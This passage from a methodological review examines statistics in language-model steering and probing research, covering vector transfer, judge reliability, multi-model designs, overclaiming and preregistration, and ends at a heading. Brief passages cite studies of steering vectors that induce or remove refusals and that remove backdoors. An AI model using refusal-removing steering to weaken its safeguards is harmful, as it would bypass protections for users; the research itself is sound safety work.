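Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tested whether the source or the target setting determines how well a borrowed vector works. In each of three models, they moved vectors between four kinds of hint on GPQA, and between three datasets with one kind of hint. The borrowed vector's effect correlated strongly with the native effect in the target setting (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with the vector's effect in its source setting (0.11 and 0.22).

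The high correlations are partly an artefact, because a borrowed effect and the corresponding native effect use the same questions and the same unsteered run. If the unsteered model mentions the hint 5 points more often than usual in that run, both effects come out 5 points too low. If steering did nothing anywhere, and the unsteered, native and borrowed runs had independent errors with the same variance, e², each measured effect would have variance 2e² and the two would share e², so their correlation would still be about 0.5. The low correlations get no such boost, because the source setting has its own questions and its own unsteered run.

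The researchers checked this by splitting each target setting's questions into random halves. They computed the native effect on one half and the borrowed effects on the other, which removes the shared noise. The correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets, averaged over 500 random splits.

Estimates from half the sample are noisier, which lowers the correlation between native and borrowed effects even when the true relationship is perfect. The correction divides this correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the native and borrowed effects. Reliability is the correlation between two estimates of the same effect from different halves. If both reliabilities were 0.75, a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.75. In the study, the reliabilities were about as large as the correlations between native and borrowed effects across halves, so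 the corrected values are consistent with 1. The correction is imprecise for the hints because the true effects differ little.

The check addresses shared noise but not the small number of settings. The 36 transfers between hints involve only 12 combinations of model and hint, and the 18 transfers between datasets involve only nine combinations of model and dataset. The large effect on MMLU in Gemma-3 12B probably accounts for much of the 0.97 correlation. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues also chose the steering layer separately for each setting, so differences between settings may partly reflect differences between layers.

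Tan and colleagues also conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Across their datasets, the rank correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on changed prompts. Steering transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The rank correlation between the transfer ratio and the difference in behaviour was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. This is inconvenient because people most want to steer a model when its behaviour is far from what they need.

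### A weaker response or a shifted curve

Even a precise ratio applies only to the steering strength at which the researcher measured it. Suppose a vector's effect in its original setting is 80 × α²/(α² + 4²) percentage points, where α is the steering strength. The effect approaches 80 points as α increases and reaches half of that at α = 4. In one new setting, the effect is half as large at every strength. In another, the maximum is still 80 points, but the effect reaches half of that at α = 6.9.

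| Strength | Original effect | Weaker response (ratio) | Shifted curve (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 (0.50) | 6 (0.38) |
| 4 | 40 | 20 (0.50) | 20 (0.50) |
| 8 | 64 | 32 (0.50) | 46 (0.71) |
| 16 | 75 | 38 (0.50) | 67 (0.89) |

A study that tested only strength 4 would report a ratio of 0.5 for both cases. Increasing the strength recovers most of the effect in the second case, provided the text stays coherent, but can't do so in the first.

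Researchers usually set steering strength in ordinary chat and then use the vector in agents, where the model works through several steps with tools and formatted instructions. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured the effects of vectors that induce or remove refusals across a range of strengths in both contexts. In all five cases of the main analysis, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.05 to 0.84 in one Qwen2.5-7B case. Depending on the strength tested, each model would have appeared to either amplify or weaken the vector's effect in agents.

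Pinto proposes comparing the steering strengths that produce half the maximum effect, known in pharmacology as the EC50. In Llama, the EC50 was 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent, so the agent needed 21% more strength. For the same case in Qwen, it was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent, so the agent needed 37% less. But when chat and the agent were compared at one strength in each model, the ratio of their effects was close to 1 (1.00 and 1.04), with overlapping intervals.

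Midpoints are best compared as ratios, because the scale of steering strength differs between models. The agent midpoint was 886 lower than the chat midpoint in Gemma-3-12B and 12 lower in Qwen, but in both cases it was about 62% of the chat midpoint.

Fitting the midpoint requires a curve that rises and then levels off. In one OLMo-2-7B case, the effect in the agent rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and dropped to −0.005 at strength 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted curve placed the midpoint during this drop, which produced the largest apparent increase in required strength in the study. Pinto excluded the case from the conclusions. The inverted U that Bas and Novak observed would cause the same error in any study that fits an S-shaped curve without checking coherence.

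A shifted midpoint also describes the change only partly. Pinto's test rejected a pure shift in three of the five cases. The direction of the shift was stable, but its size varied up to threefold depending on the formula used for the curve. Llama is the only model in the accepted results that clearly needed stronger steering when acting as an agent. Pinto also discarded incoherent answers, which in one accepted case left as few as 8 of 200 prompts at a single steering strength.

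In an earlier 2026 paper, Pinto reported the ratio as a constant for each model, classified some models as amplifying steering in agents and others as weakening it, and obtained no ratio for three model families. The newer paper rejects that classification and attributes the missing ratios to the choice of strengths. Pinto also preregistered a method for predicting the shift, but it failed on new data, so for now researchers have to measure both curves.

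### Reliability of language-model judges

Most of these free-text results depend on a judge model, whose errors can shrink an effect or create one. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues used a single judge and acknowledge that they didn't check it against human labels or a second judge.

Suppose the judge flags 90% of the texts that mention a hint and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If these rates are the same with and without steering, the measured change is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true one, so a gain of 10 points appears as 8. This factor cancels in a transfer ratio, but not if steering changes how often the judge is wrong. If half the texts mention the hint in both conditions, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the rest without steering and 15% with it, the measured effect is +5 points although the true rate hasn't changed. The judge therefore needs to be checked separately on steered and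 unsteered text, by people who don't know which is which.

For numerical grades, the usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, which treats all the grades of one item as a cluster. Values above 0.75 count as good. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for a related task, in which one model describes what a component of a neural network responds to and another grades the description. For one type of grade in the small model Pythia-160M, the average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the grades of individual components were unstable, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.15.

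These numbers don't apply directly to steering, because van der Ben and colleagues kept the grading model fixed and varied other parts of the procedure. Reliability also depended heavily on the type of grade. When they reworded the descriptions, the intraclass correlation was 0.82 for the type just mentioned and 0.24 for another. A published reliability figure for one judge and prompt therefore can't replace measuring reliability for a new pair.

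Grades of individual texts need especially high reliability if researchers want to count anti-steerable inputs, because each effect is a difference between two grades. If the grades have reliability ρ, and steered and unsteered grades of the same input have correlation r, the reliability of the difference is

(ρ − r)/(1 − r).

With ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.6, half the variation in the apparent effects is noise from the judge. When the average effect is positive, this noise also pushes the measured share of anti-steerable inputs towards 50%.

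A report should name the judge model and its version, print the grading prompt and settings, and give the number of missing grades in each condition. Regrading a sample with a reworded prompt and with a second judge shows how much the results depend on those choices. It is harder to collect enough human labels to compare the judge's error rates between conditions. If each condition has 100 texts that humans labelled as lacking the behaviour, and the judge grades about 90% of them correctly, the estimated difference in error rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If half of all texts lack the behaviour, a difference of that size could shift the measured steering effect by 4 points.

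## Multi-model studies: when a finding holds across models

A steering method that works in one model may have no effect in another, and most steering papers test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. How well each method worked depended heavily on the model.

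### Three steering methods in up to 36 models

*DoLa* is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It converts the activations of an earlier layer into next-token probabilities and favours tokens whose probability has risen most by the final layer. The method is based on the idea that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. The original study reported results only for first-generation Llama models.

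Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models after correcting a scoring problem in the original study. That study had added up scores that were not true log-probabilities, so the length of an answer could affect its score. The correction reduced the gain for Llama 7B on one TruthfulQA measure from 23 points to 11.

They also measured how often a model ranks the correct answer first. DoLa raised this rate by 6 points in Llama 7B and 3 points in Pythia 6.9B, left it unchanged in five models and lowered it by 2 to 5 points in the other three. Llama 7B belongs to the family tested in the original study, so the evidence about new models comes from the other nine. Their average change is −0.8 points, with a t-interval from −2.5 to +1.0. This comparison is biased in DoLa's favour because the researchers reported each model's result at its best-scoring settings.

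They suggest an explanation for the failures. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stay low and then jump at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one reveals little about which answer is right.

The other two methods, *function vectors* and *task vectors*, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads (parts of an attention block) that contribute most to a task. A task vector is the activation at one layer when the prompt contains examples. The researcher runs a prompt without examples and either adds the function vector to its activations or replaces them with the task vector. If the method works, the model answers as if the prompt had included the examples.

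Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. They counted the combinations of model and task in which the vector recovered a given share of the accuracy with five examples:

| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after a search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
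| at least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |

Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions with function vectors, but worse with task vectors.

The search tried eight numbers of attention heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model. Each setting was scored on only 50 word pairs, and the best score counted. Suppose five examples give 80% accuracy, so a vector must reach 72% to recover 90% of it. A vector with a true accuracy of 62% at ten settings with independent errors would have a best score of about 73% on average. The 52% in the table is therefore probably too high. A quarter of the combinations did not reach even half of the five-example accuracy, and these failures are convincing because the search inflates scores.

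The study also didn't test every method on all 36 models. It tested DoLa on ten, and its main comparison of function and task vectors shows 29, nine of which are instruction-tuned versions of others in the list. None of the three methods is the ordinary difference-of-means vector, so the study doesn't show how often that vector fails in new models.

### A result that changed sign with the list of models

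Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, studied which layer a probe should come from, using 29 base models and 17 concepts, such as sarcasm and deception. For each of the 493 combinations, Henry computed the difference between the means of the positive and negative examples at every layer. The resulting direction changes a great deal between layers while the model is separating the two sets of examples. Henry therefore uses the first layer after this phase, called the handoff layer.

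Henry scored each layer by removing the concept's direction from its activations and measuring how much of the separation between positive and negative examples disappeared by the final layer. The handoff layer scored higher than the layer with the greatest separation in 341 of 493 combinations (69.2%). A one-sided Wilcoxon test on one win rate per model gave p = 0.001.

However, the handoff layer is always at least as deep as the layer it was compared with, and a later change leaves the model fewer layers in which to recover. Henry therefore compared it with other layers at a similar depth. In the first version of this control, the method won 94.5% of comparisons, but it removed directions at 2.57 layers on average, while the control removed them at only one. When both used the same number of layers, the method won 263 of 493 comparisons (53.3%), which is close to chance.

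Four models had measurement problems. Without them, the win rate rose to 61.2% and the average difference went from 5.7 points against the method to 3.6 points in its favour. Henry also tried the list of models from a companion paper, and two ways of testing each list:

| Models included | Method wins | Average difference (points) | p, from win rates | p, from median differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
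| All 29 | 53.3% | −5.7 | 0.456 | 0.804 |
| 25, without two GPT-2 and two Gemma-2 models | 61.2% | +3.6 | 0.037 | 0.104 |
| 25, from the companion paper | 55.8% | −5.6 | 0.242 | 0.563 |
| 23, excluded by neither paper | 60.1% | +3.4 | 0.055 | 0.162 |

Only one of the eight p-values is below 0.05, and Henry does not claim an effect. A paper that reported only the combination with that p-value would have appeared to show an effect in 25 models.

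The average changes sign because two models dominate it. In gpt2 and gpt2-medium, removing the direction at the handoff layer often *increased* the separation. Their differences were −73 and −145 points, while every other model's difference was within ±21. The median of the 29 model averages is +0.3, so the typical model shows almost no difference.

### What to fix in advance

A study can exclude 4 of its 29 models in 23,751 ways. Researchers don't try every combination, but they notice which models spoil a result and look harder for problems in those models. An exclusion is much more credible if researchers set the rule for it before they had the results and based it on measurements separate from those results.

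Henry's two pairs of exclusions differ in this respect. For Gemma-2-2B, Henry split the training pairs in half and computed the direction from each half. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. Researchers can run this check before testing the method and set a limit, such as 0.9, in advance. Henry also excluded the larger Gemma-2 model, but did not run the check on it.

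The GPT-2 models were excluded because removing the direction increased the separation. Henry plausibly argues that the score doesn't measure what it should in these models. But the increase is the worst possible result for the method, so excluding models where it occurs will make the method look better.

Researchers also have to choose how to average before seeing the results, because each kind of average measures something different. A win rate measures how often the method is better, but not by how much. A mean gives the expected gain for a model picked at random from the list, but one extreme model can determine it. A median describes the typical model, but doesn't show rare, severe failures. For Henry's 25 models, a t-test on the model averages gives p = 0.02, while the two tests in the table give 0.04 and 0.10. All three tests are defensible, so researchers who choose after seeing the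 p-values can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want.

A plan for a multi-model study should therefore state:

- which models are eligible, for example all base models under 15 billion parameters from named families;
- which measurements lead to exclusion, and at what value;
- whether models or families count equally;
- the main statistic and test.

The result for all eligible models should appear in the paper even if the plan excludes some of them.

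Claims about kinds of models need the same care, because they rest on even fewer cases. An earlier version of Henry's paper, with 23 models, reported that the handoff layer was better in 11 of 13 models with one type of attention block and 2 of 7 with another (p = 0.02). With 29 models, the counts were 13 of 17 and 6 of 9 (p = 0.46). The added models explain only part of the change. Three of the 20 models in the first comparison gave the opposite result when Henry measured them again, and the win rate of Pythia-160M fell from 59% to 29% with the same number of training pairs. Researchers who sort models into successes and failures should repeat the measurement on some of them to find out how often the label changes.

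### Resampling models and leaving out families

To get an interval for new models, researchers can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole models and keeps each model's results together. For Henry's 25 models, with 17 results each, the interval for the average difference would run from roughly 1 to 6 points. A t-interval over the 25 model averages is similar, from 0.7 to 6.5 points.

Both intervals treat the 25 models as independent, but they come from seven families:

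| Family | Models | Method wins | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3 | 94% | +11.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 71% | +5.8 |
| OPT | 5 | 68% | +4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 48% | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 (the two larger models) | 2 | 32% | −2.8 |
| Mistral | 1 | 24% | −3.0 |
| Phi | 1 | 12% | −4.0 |

The method has a clear advantage in three families, Pythia, OPT and Llama, which supply 16 of the 25 models. If each family counts equally, the win rate is 49.8% instead of 61.2%. The average difference is +1.7 points, with a t-interval from −3.7 to +7.1. The apparent advantage across the 25 models thus depends on how many models from those three families were included.

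Weighting families equally has the drawback that a single Mistral model counts as much as eight Pythia models. This weighting suits a claim about a new family, while weighting models equally suits a claim about more models from a similar mix of families.

A simpler check is to drop each family in turn and recompute the average. For the 25 models, the average stays between +2.5 and +4.6 points, so no single family determines its sign. But the t-test over models is no longer significant without Pythia (p = 0.17) or without Llama (p = 0.09).

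Dropping a model family from the average shows how much that family influences it. If the method has settings to choose, researchers should also run a stricter *leave-one-family-out* test. They choose the layer, the strength and any exclusion limits using all families but one, apply the method unchanged to the family left out, and repeat this for each family. This works like leaving out datasets, and base models and their instruction-tuned versions must always stay on the same side of the split.

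A leave-one-family-out test can still mislead if researchers designed the method while looking at all the families. Pinto wanted to predict how the steering strength a model needs changes between chat and agent use. The predictor looked promising because it had ranked the first few models perfectly. In a leave-one-family-out test on four families, its average error was 0.28 units of strength, compared with 9.39 for predicting the average of the other families. Pinto then registered a prediction for a new family, Gemma-3, before measuring it. Pinto predicted that Gemma-3 would need more strength in agent use than in chat, but it needed much less.

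All four families in the earlier test had shifts in the same direction, so the test could not show whether the predictor got the direction right. Each family had also influenced the choice of predictor, even though it was left out of the fitting. Only the fifth family, which had no influence on that choice, could test whether the predictor transfers to new families.

### Carrying a vector from one model to another

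Da Silva and colleagues refitted their methods in every model, as did Henry. Other studies build a steering vector in one model, A, and use a learned linear map to transfer it to another, B. To fit the map, researchers find the matrix M and constant c that bring M·a + c as close as possible to b, where a and b are the two models' activations at matching positions in the same texts. They usually add a penalty on large entries in M, and they should check the fit on other texts. They then multiply A's steering vector by M and add the result to B's activations. The constant drops out because a steering vector is a difference between activations.

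If A has 4,096 dimensions and B has 5,120, M contains about 21 million numbers. Each dimension of b is predicted using 4,096 weights, so the fit needs many thousands of token positions. The number of texts matters too, because neighbouring positions are similar.

The choice of texts used to fit the map can make the transfer trivial. If the researcher uses the same contrasting prompts that produced A's vector, and the fit is perfect, multiplying A's mean difference by M gives the mean difference of B's own activations, which is B's native vector. The experiment would then show only that steering works in B. Using texts unrelated to the concept avoids this problem. A useful negative control is a map of the same form, fitted the same way after shuffling which text in A goes with which text in B, so that it contains no information about how the two models correspond.

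In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to transfer vectors between models for two safety tasks: controlling the refusal of harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). They report that the transferred vectors changed the models' outputs predictably, and that small models could help align larger ones. Their experiments cover three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which provide only three observations for generalizing to new families. Even if the method worked in all three, the result could not be significant in a sign-flip test.

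Oozeer and colleagues also mapped activations between base models and their fine-tuned versions, and used the maps to switch a model between two kinds of behaviour. Transfer within such a pair is probably easier, because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. A paper should report these pairs separately from pairs of independently trained models.

Studies of this kind can report many results from very few models, as Sadeghi and Becker did with 12 results from three.

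### Twenty pairs from five models

Five models give 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of a source and a target, but these are not 20 independent observations. The pair in which a vector goes from model A to model B shares at least one model with 13 of the other 19 pairs. If B is easy to steer, all four pairs with B as the target will look good.

The effect for source i and target j can be written as

effect = μ + sᵢ + tⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

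where μ is the average, s is what the source contributes, t is what the target contributes and e is specific to the pair. If these parts are independent of one another, the variance of the average over all ordered pairs of n models is

var(s)/n + var(t)/n + var(e)/(n(n − 1)).

Suppose the effects have a total variance of 100, of which 20 comes from sources, 40 from targets and 40 from particular pairs. With five models, the variance of the average is 20/5 + 40/5 + 40/20 = 14, and the standard error is 3.7 points. Treating the 20 pairs as independent gives a variance of 100/20 = 5 and a standard error of 2.2 points. The 20 pairs estimate the average about as precisely as seven independent observations would.

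Averaging the four results for each target and running a t-test on the five averages is better, but it still misses part of the variation. All five averages use nearly the same sources, so differences between sources mostly cancel when the test measures the spread of the averages. In the example, the standard error would be about 3.2 points instead of 3.7. This test is appropriate for a claim about applying vectors from these five sources to new targets.

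The comparisons with native vectors are also not independent of one another, because the 20 transferred results share only five native ones. Each native result is used four times, so an error in one shifts four of the 20 differences.

Agarwal (2026), whose results Pinto summarises, moved steering vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native vectors. The win rate measures whether steering had an effect, not how large the effect was. Agarwal reports that the advantage was not significant (paired t = 1.85, 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.14). Four degrees of freedom are consistent with a test on five averages, one per model, which is far more appropriate than a test on 20 pairs.

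If the test concerns the gap between 71.0% and 68.0%, the standard error is 3.0/1.85 = 1.6 points. The critical t for 4 degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +7.5 points. Pinto's summary does not state explicitly which gap the test covers, and the paper also reports a baseline win rate of 65.7%. If the test does cover the 3.0-point gap, transferred vectors could be slightly worse than native ones or considerably better. The interval excludes a loss of more than 1.5 points, which suggests that transfer lowers the win rate little, if at all, but this would be a non-inferiority claim, which needs a margin chosen beforehand.

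If the true gap were 3 points and the spread between models were as large as this result implies, a t-test would need about 14 models for 80% power. Fourteen models form 182 ordered pairs, so the experiment would be about nine times as large. Testing a random selection of those pairs would make the experiment smaller while keeping all 14 models.

The 71.0% is probably inflated because it uses the best positive strength for each pair. At a fixed strength, the same method had an average effect of −0.004. Between one and four strengths were usable, depending on the model and method. With four equally good strengths and independent errors, picking the best adds about one standard error on average, so a comparison of methods is fair only if each method has the same number of usable strengths.

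To get a confidence interval for a result measured on pairs of models, researchers can bootstrap the models and form the pairs from each draw. They keep every ordered pair of different models, counting it as often as it occurs. If the draw is A, A, C, D and E, the pair from A to C counts twice.

With only five models, such an interval is too narrow, as it is for simple averages. Leaving out one model at a time is at least as informative. Each omission removes 8 of the 20 pairs, four in which the model is the source and four in which it is the target. The five resulting averages fit in one line of a paper and show whether the result depends on a single model. For a claim about model families, researchers should leave out one family at a time, removing every pair that has a model from that family as source or target.

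### Models that exist and models that could exist

Even a study with many models and the right test does not use a random sample of possible models. Many of the available models share training data and design choices. Henry's list stops at 14 billion parameters because four larger models did not fit in memory, and it leaves out models that use only part of their network for each token. An interval computed from the 29 models does not apply to these omitted kinds.

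If a method works in some models and fails in others, researchers can look for a property that separates the two groups, then use that property instead of an average to predict the outcome in a new model. This is better than describing only the models tested and inferring nothing about others, which is safe but less useful because readers usually want to apply the method to a model that came out later.

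Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and attention heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and context lengths, and found no pattern that explained where steering failed. They also suspected that a late stage of training on higher-quality text was responsible, so they compared versions of OLMo, a model with public checkpoints, from the end of each training stage. They found no significant difference. Comparing versions of one model is informative because most other things stay the same, but they did this for only one model and don't consider the question settled.

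Henry's check with split training data is more promising. Gemma-2-2B contained the concepts, since probes trained on half the examples classified the other half with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999. But the difference of means was unstable because the contrast between paired texts was spread over many more directions than in other models. Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2B would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. Researchers can run the check on a new model before relying on a vector there, whether or not the earlier models were a random sample. The evidence for the check is still thin, because it comes from eight models and the method failed in only one of them. Henry has also not tested whether the method works in Gemma-2-2B with more pairs.

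## Reviews of published practice and the reporting rules they support

A well-run study can still mislead if its authors claim more than the evidence shows. One review has counted how often this may happen in research on the internals of language models. Existing checklists mostly cover error bars, data splits and settings, and less often cover how many independent datasets or models support a claim.

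### How strongly papers word their claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared wording with evidence for 186 claims from 50 papers. They used three levels of claim from Judea Pearl's work on causality:

- *association*, meaning that two things go together, which is what a probe shows;
- *intervention*, meaning that changing one thing changes another on average, which is what steering shows;
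- *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened for one particular input if something had been different.

The coders gave each claim one level for its method and one for its wording. They classified "predicts" and "is decodable from" as association, and "mediates" and "causally affects" as intervention. They classified "encodes", "represents" and "computes" as counterfactual, along with claims that a mechanism is unique or necessary. Claiming that a model "encodes" a property is therefore two levels too strong when the evidence comes from a probe, and claiming that a vector "controls" a concept is one level too strong when the evidence comes from steering.

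One claim was purely conceptual and got no score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%) were too strong, 76 by one level and 23 by two. Resampling whole papers gives a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. In 12 of the 99, the overstatement depended only on a conventional verb or on the word "the", as in "the circuit". Counting those 12 as acceptable lowers the share to 47.0%.

The problem looks worse for probing than it does overall. A gap of two levels, the largest the scale allows, is possible only when the evidence is an association. Of the 36 claims that rested on associational methods, which include probes, 23 (nearly two thirds) had a gap this large. Lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the strong wording, because the share was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere.

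### How far the coders agreed

Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus, then repeated it from fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had set a minimum of 0.6 in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but only 0.56 for the level of the wording. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for 34% of the claims.

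When Opus repeated the coding with a single fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9% of claims. The range of 47% to 54% therefore understates how much the result depends on the coding procedure. A human-supervised check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of them, mostly to the recorded location of a claim in the paper.

A bigger difficulty is that many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read a property from the activations. The coding rules put the word at the highest level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, the lowest level. If the coders had followed the checklist, many of the gaps in probing papers would have disappeared. The coders also gave hedged claims such as "may encode" the same level as unhedged ones.

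The review therefore measures how a reader could interpret a sentence, not what its authors meant. Joshi and colleagues say the review is not evidence against the findings themselves. It does support the rule that a claim should include the measurement. For example, "A linear probe predicts the label on new questions with an AUROC of 0.85" leaves little to interpret.

Their checklist also has authors state which alternative explanations remain, what they varied to test robustness, and which models, tasks and languages the result applies to. Stating the models, tasks and languages matters most for transfer. The review doesn't report how many papers claimed transfer without testing it.

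Searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no audit that counts error bars, random seeds or significance tests in probing and steering papers. The closest paper is *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which examines ten papers, two of them on probing, for the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. Individual papers with statistical faults are easy to find, but nobody seems to have measured how common these faults are.

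### What existing checklists require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reprints its guidelines on statistics. To answer "yes", authors should give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should also state

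- which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the train/test split, the starting weights or a random draw;
- how they calculated them, and under what assumptions;
- whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error.

Following these rules would prevent many unclear plots, but a paper can satisfy all of them and still mislead readers about whether its results transfer to other datasets or models. Suppose researchers refit a probe with ten random seeds on one dataset in one model and report the standard error over seeds. They have named the source of variation and the method, but the error bar doesn't show how much the result would vary across datasets or models. The guidelines don't require authors to match the source of variation to the claim.

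Authors can also comply without telling readers much. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an interpretability paper, justifies a "yes" on the grounds that the error bars are much smaller than the effects and that "all effects are statistically significant". The justification does not include a test, sample size or source of variation, though these may appear elsewhere in the paper.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of probing and steering on medical cases, gives a Wilson interval for each proportion and bootstrap intervals for AUROC, with the number of resamples. It compares steered and unsteered results with McNemar's test. The authors released their code, the model outputs and the physician-written cases, and they offer the real patient messages on request. The paper covers all of this in one paragraph on statistics and another on data.

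NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), from a conference on language processing, is older but more useful for the choice of layer and strength. It covers the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the limits of each setting, the method of choosing among them and summary statistics over all the results. A researcher who builds 480 probes and keeps six would have to report both numbers.

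Kapoor and colleagues (2024) published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. It covers leakage, uncertainty, and the contexts in which authors do not expect their findings to hold, which makes it more relevant to transfer claims than the NeurIPS guidelines. It is intended mainly for researchers in fields such as medicine and social science, but probing studies have the same structure, since they train a classifier and draw a scientific conclusion from its accuracy.

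### Reporting whether a finding is stable

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, propose that researchers report how much a finding changes when they repeat the analysis on resampled data. They studied circuits, small sets of connections inside a model that seem to produce a behaviour. For three small models and three tasks, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the data and searched for the circuit again using each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

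The average overlap was 0.56. With the data fixed, changing the search procedure sometimes produced circuits with almost nothing in common, and in one case the overlap with a typical circuit fell to 0.09. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

That limit doesn't carry over to steering vectors. The natural measure for vectors is the cosine similarity, and bootstrap samples make it look too high because they all come from the same data. Take a difference-of-means vector built from n pairs, and let s be q²/n, where q is again the length of the noise in one pair relative to the true difference. Two vectors from separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of about 1/(1 + s). Two vectors from bootstrap samples of one set have a cosine of about (1 + s)/(1 + 2s). For q = 10:

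| Pairs | Cosine, two separate sets | Cosine, two bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 250 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Even a vector made of pure noise would have an average bootstrap cosine of about 0.5, so researchers should compare vectors built from separate halves of the pairs, as Henry did for Gemma-2-2B.

### A study with a locked test set

Preregistration means fixing the hypothesis, analysis and criterion for success before seeing the results. A locked test set is data that the researcher opens only once, after everything else is final. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used both to study whether a model's activations contain information about an option it is about to reject.

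Gemma-4-31B read a description of a small graph and chose one of two paths. Just before the model answered, a probe had to identify the second state on the rejected path from six candidates. The graphs came in families of variants, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right for both members. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 36 right, or 2.8%.

On the development data, Sion compared 136 combinations of layer and settings on 77 pairs. The best was right in 3.0% of pairs, averaged over three seeds. A classifier that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice was right in 15.6%. Sion changed neither the probe nor the criterion after this poor result. That criterion required the probe to beat each of four baselines, with the 95% interval for each difference entirely above zero. The intervals came from resampling families. With fewer than 180 pairs or 100 families,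 the verdict would have been "insufficient".

The locked set supplied 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe was right in 2.0% of them and the text classifier in 19.5%, and the probe beat only one of the four baselines. Under the rules, this was a failure that no later analysis of the same data could reverse.

But the rules couldn't show why it failed. In exploratory work afterwards, Sion found that the probe could not reliably identify even states printed in the prompt, so it would probably have missed the rejected path whether or not the activations contained it. A positive control fixed in advance would have revealed this before Sion used up the test set. The minimum of 180 pairs did not help, because the number of pairs does not show whether a probe can detect the effect.

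Sion then wrote a second protocol for a better probe, but suspended it before generating any test data. The second step had only two possible states, one on each path, so a probe that detected the chosen state could identify the other by elimination, a problem that more test data would not have solved. A control that used elimination was right in 81.8% of development pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

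### The threshold that had to change

In Sion's third design, both members of a pair have the same two candidate answers, but a different one is correct for each. The initial plan was to count the pairs in which the probe was right both times and compare their share with 25%, the chance level for two independent guesses.

A probe's answers for the two members of a pair need not be independent. If a probe has no information about the correct answer but always gives opposite answers for the two members, it gets both right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the other half. When Sion simulated this case, the planned test gave a significant result every time.

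Sion replaced the criterion with accuracy on single graphs. An uninformed probe averages 50% on this measure, whether its two answers tend to agree or differ. The new test flips the signs of the family averages, and in simulations without a real effect it gave false positives 2.2% to 2.5% of the time, against a target of 2.5%. Sion made the change before recording any activations for this design, so the results could not have influenced it.

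This time the protocol included positive controls. The probe failed the first and passed after Sion added data and chose a new layer. It then identified the continuation of the rejected path in 52.1% of graphs (p = 0.18, 141 families). Sion considered a new locked test with about 600 families, estimated its power at about 0.35 if the true advantage over chance was 2 points, and decided not to run it.

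The decision makes sense for a significance test, because by the same calculation 80% power would require roughly 1,900 families, and a significant result at a power of 0.35 would exaggerate the advantage by about two thirds on average. The test would have been more useful for estimating the effect. A power of 0.35 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 95% interval would have extended about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate, compared with about 4 in the exploratory data. Sion reports computing costs of about $4 for the whole project, so a larger test was probably affordable too.

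### The case against strict rules

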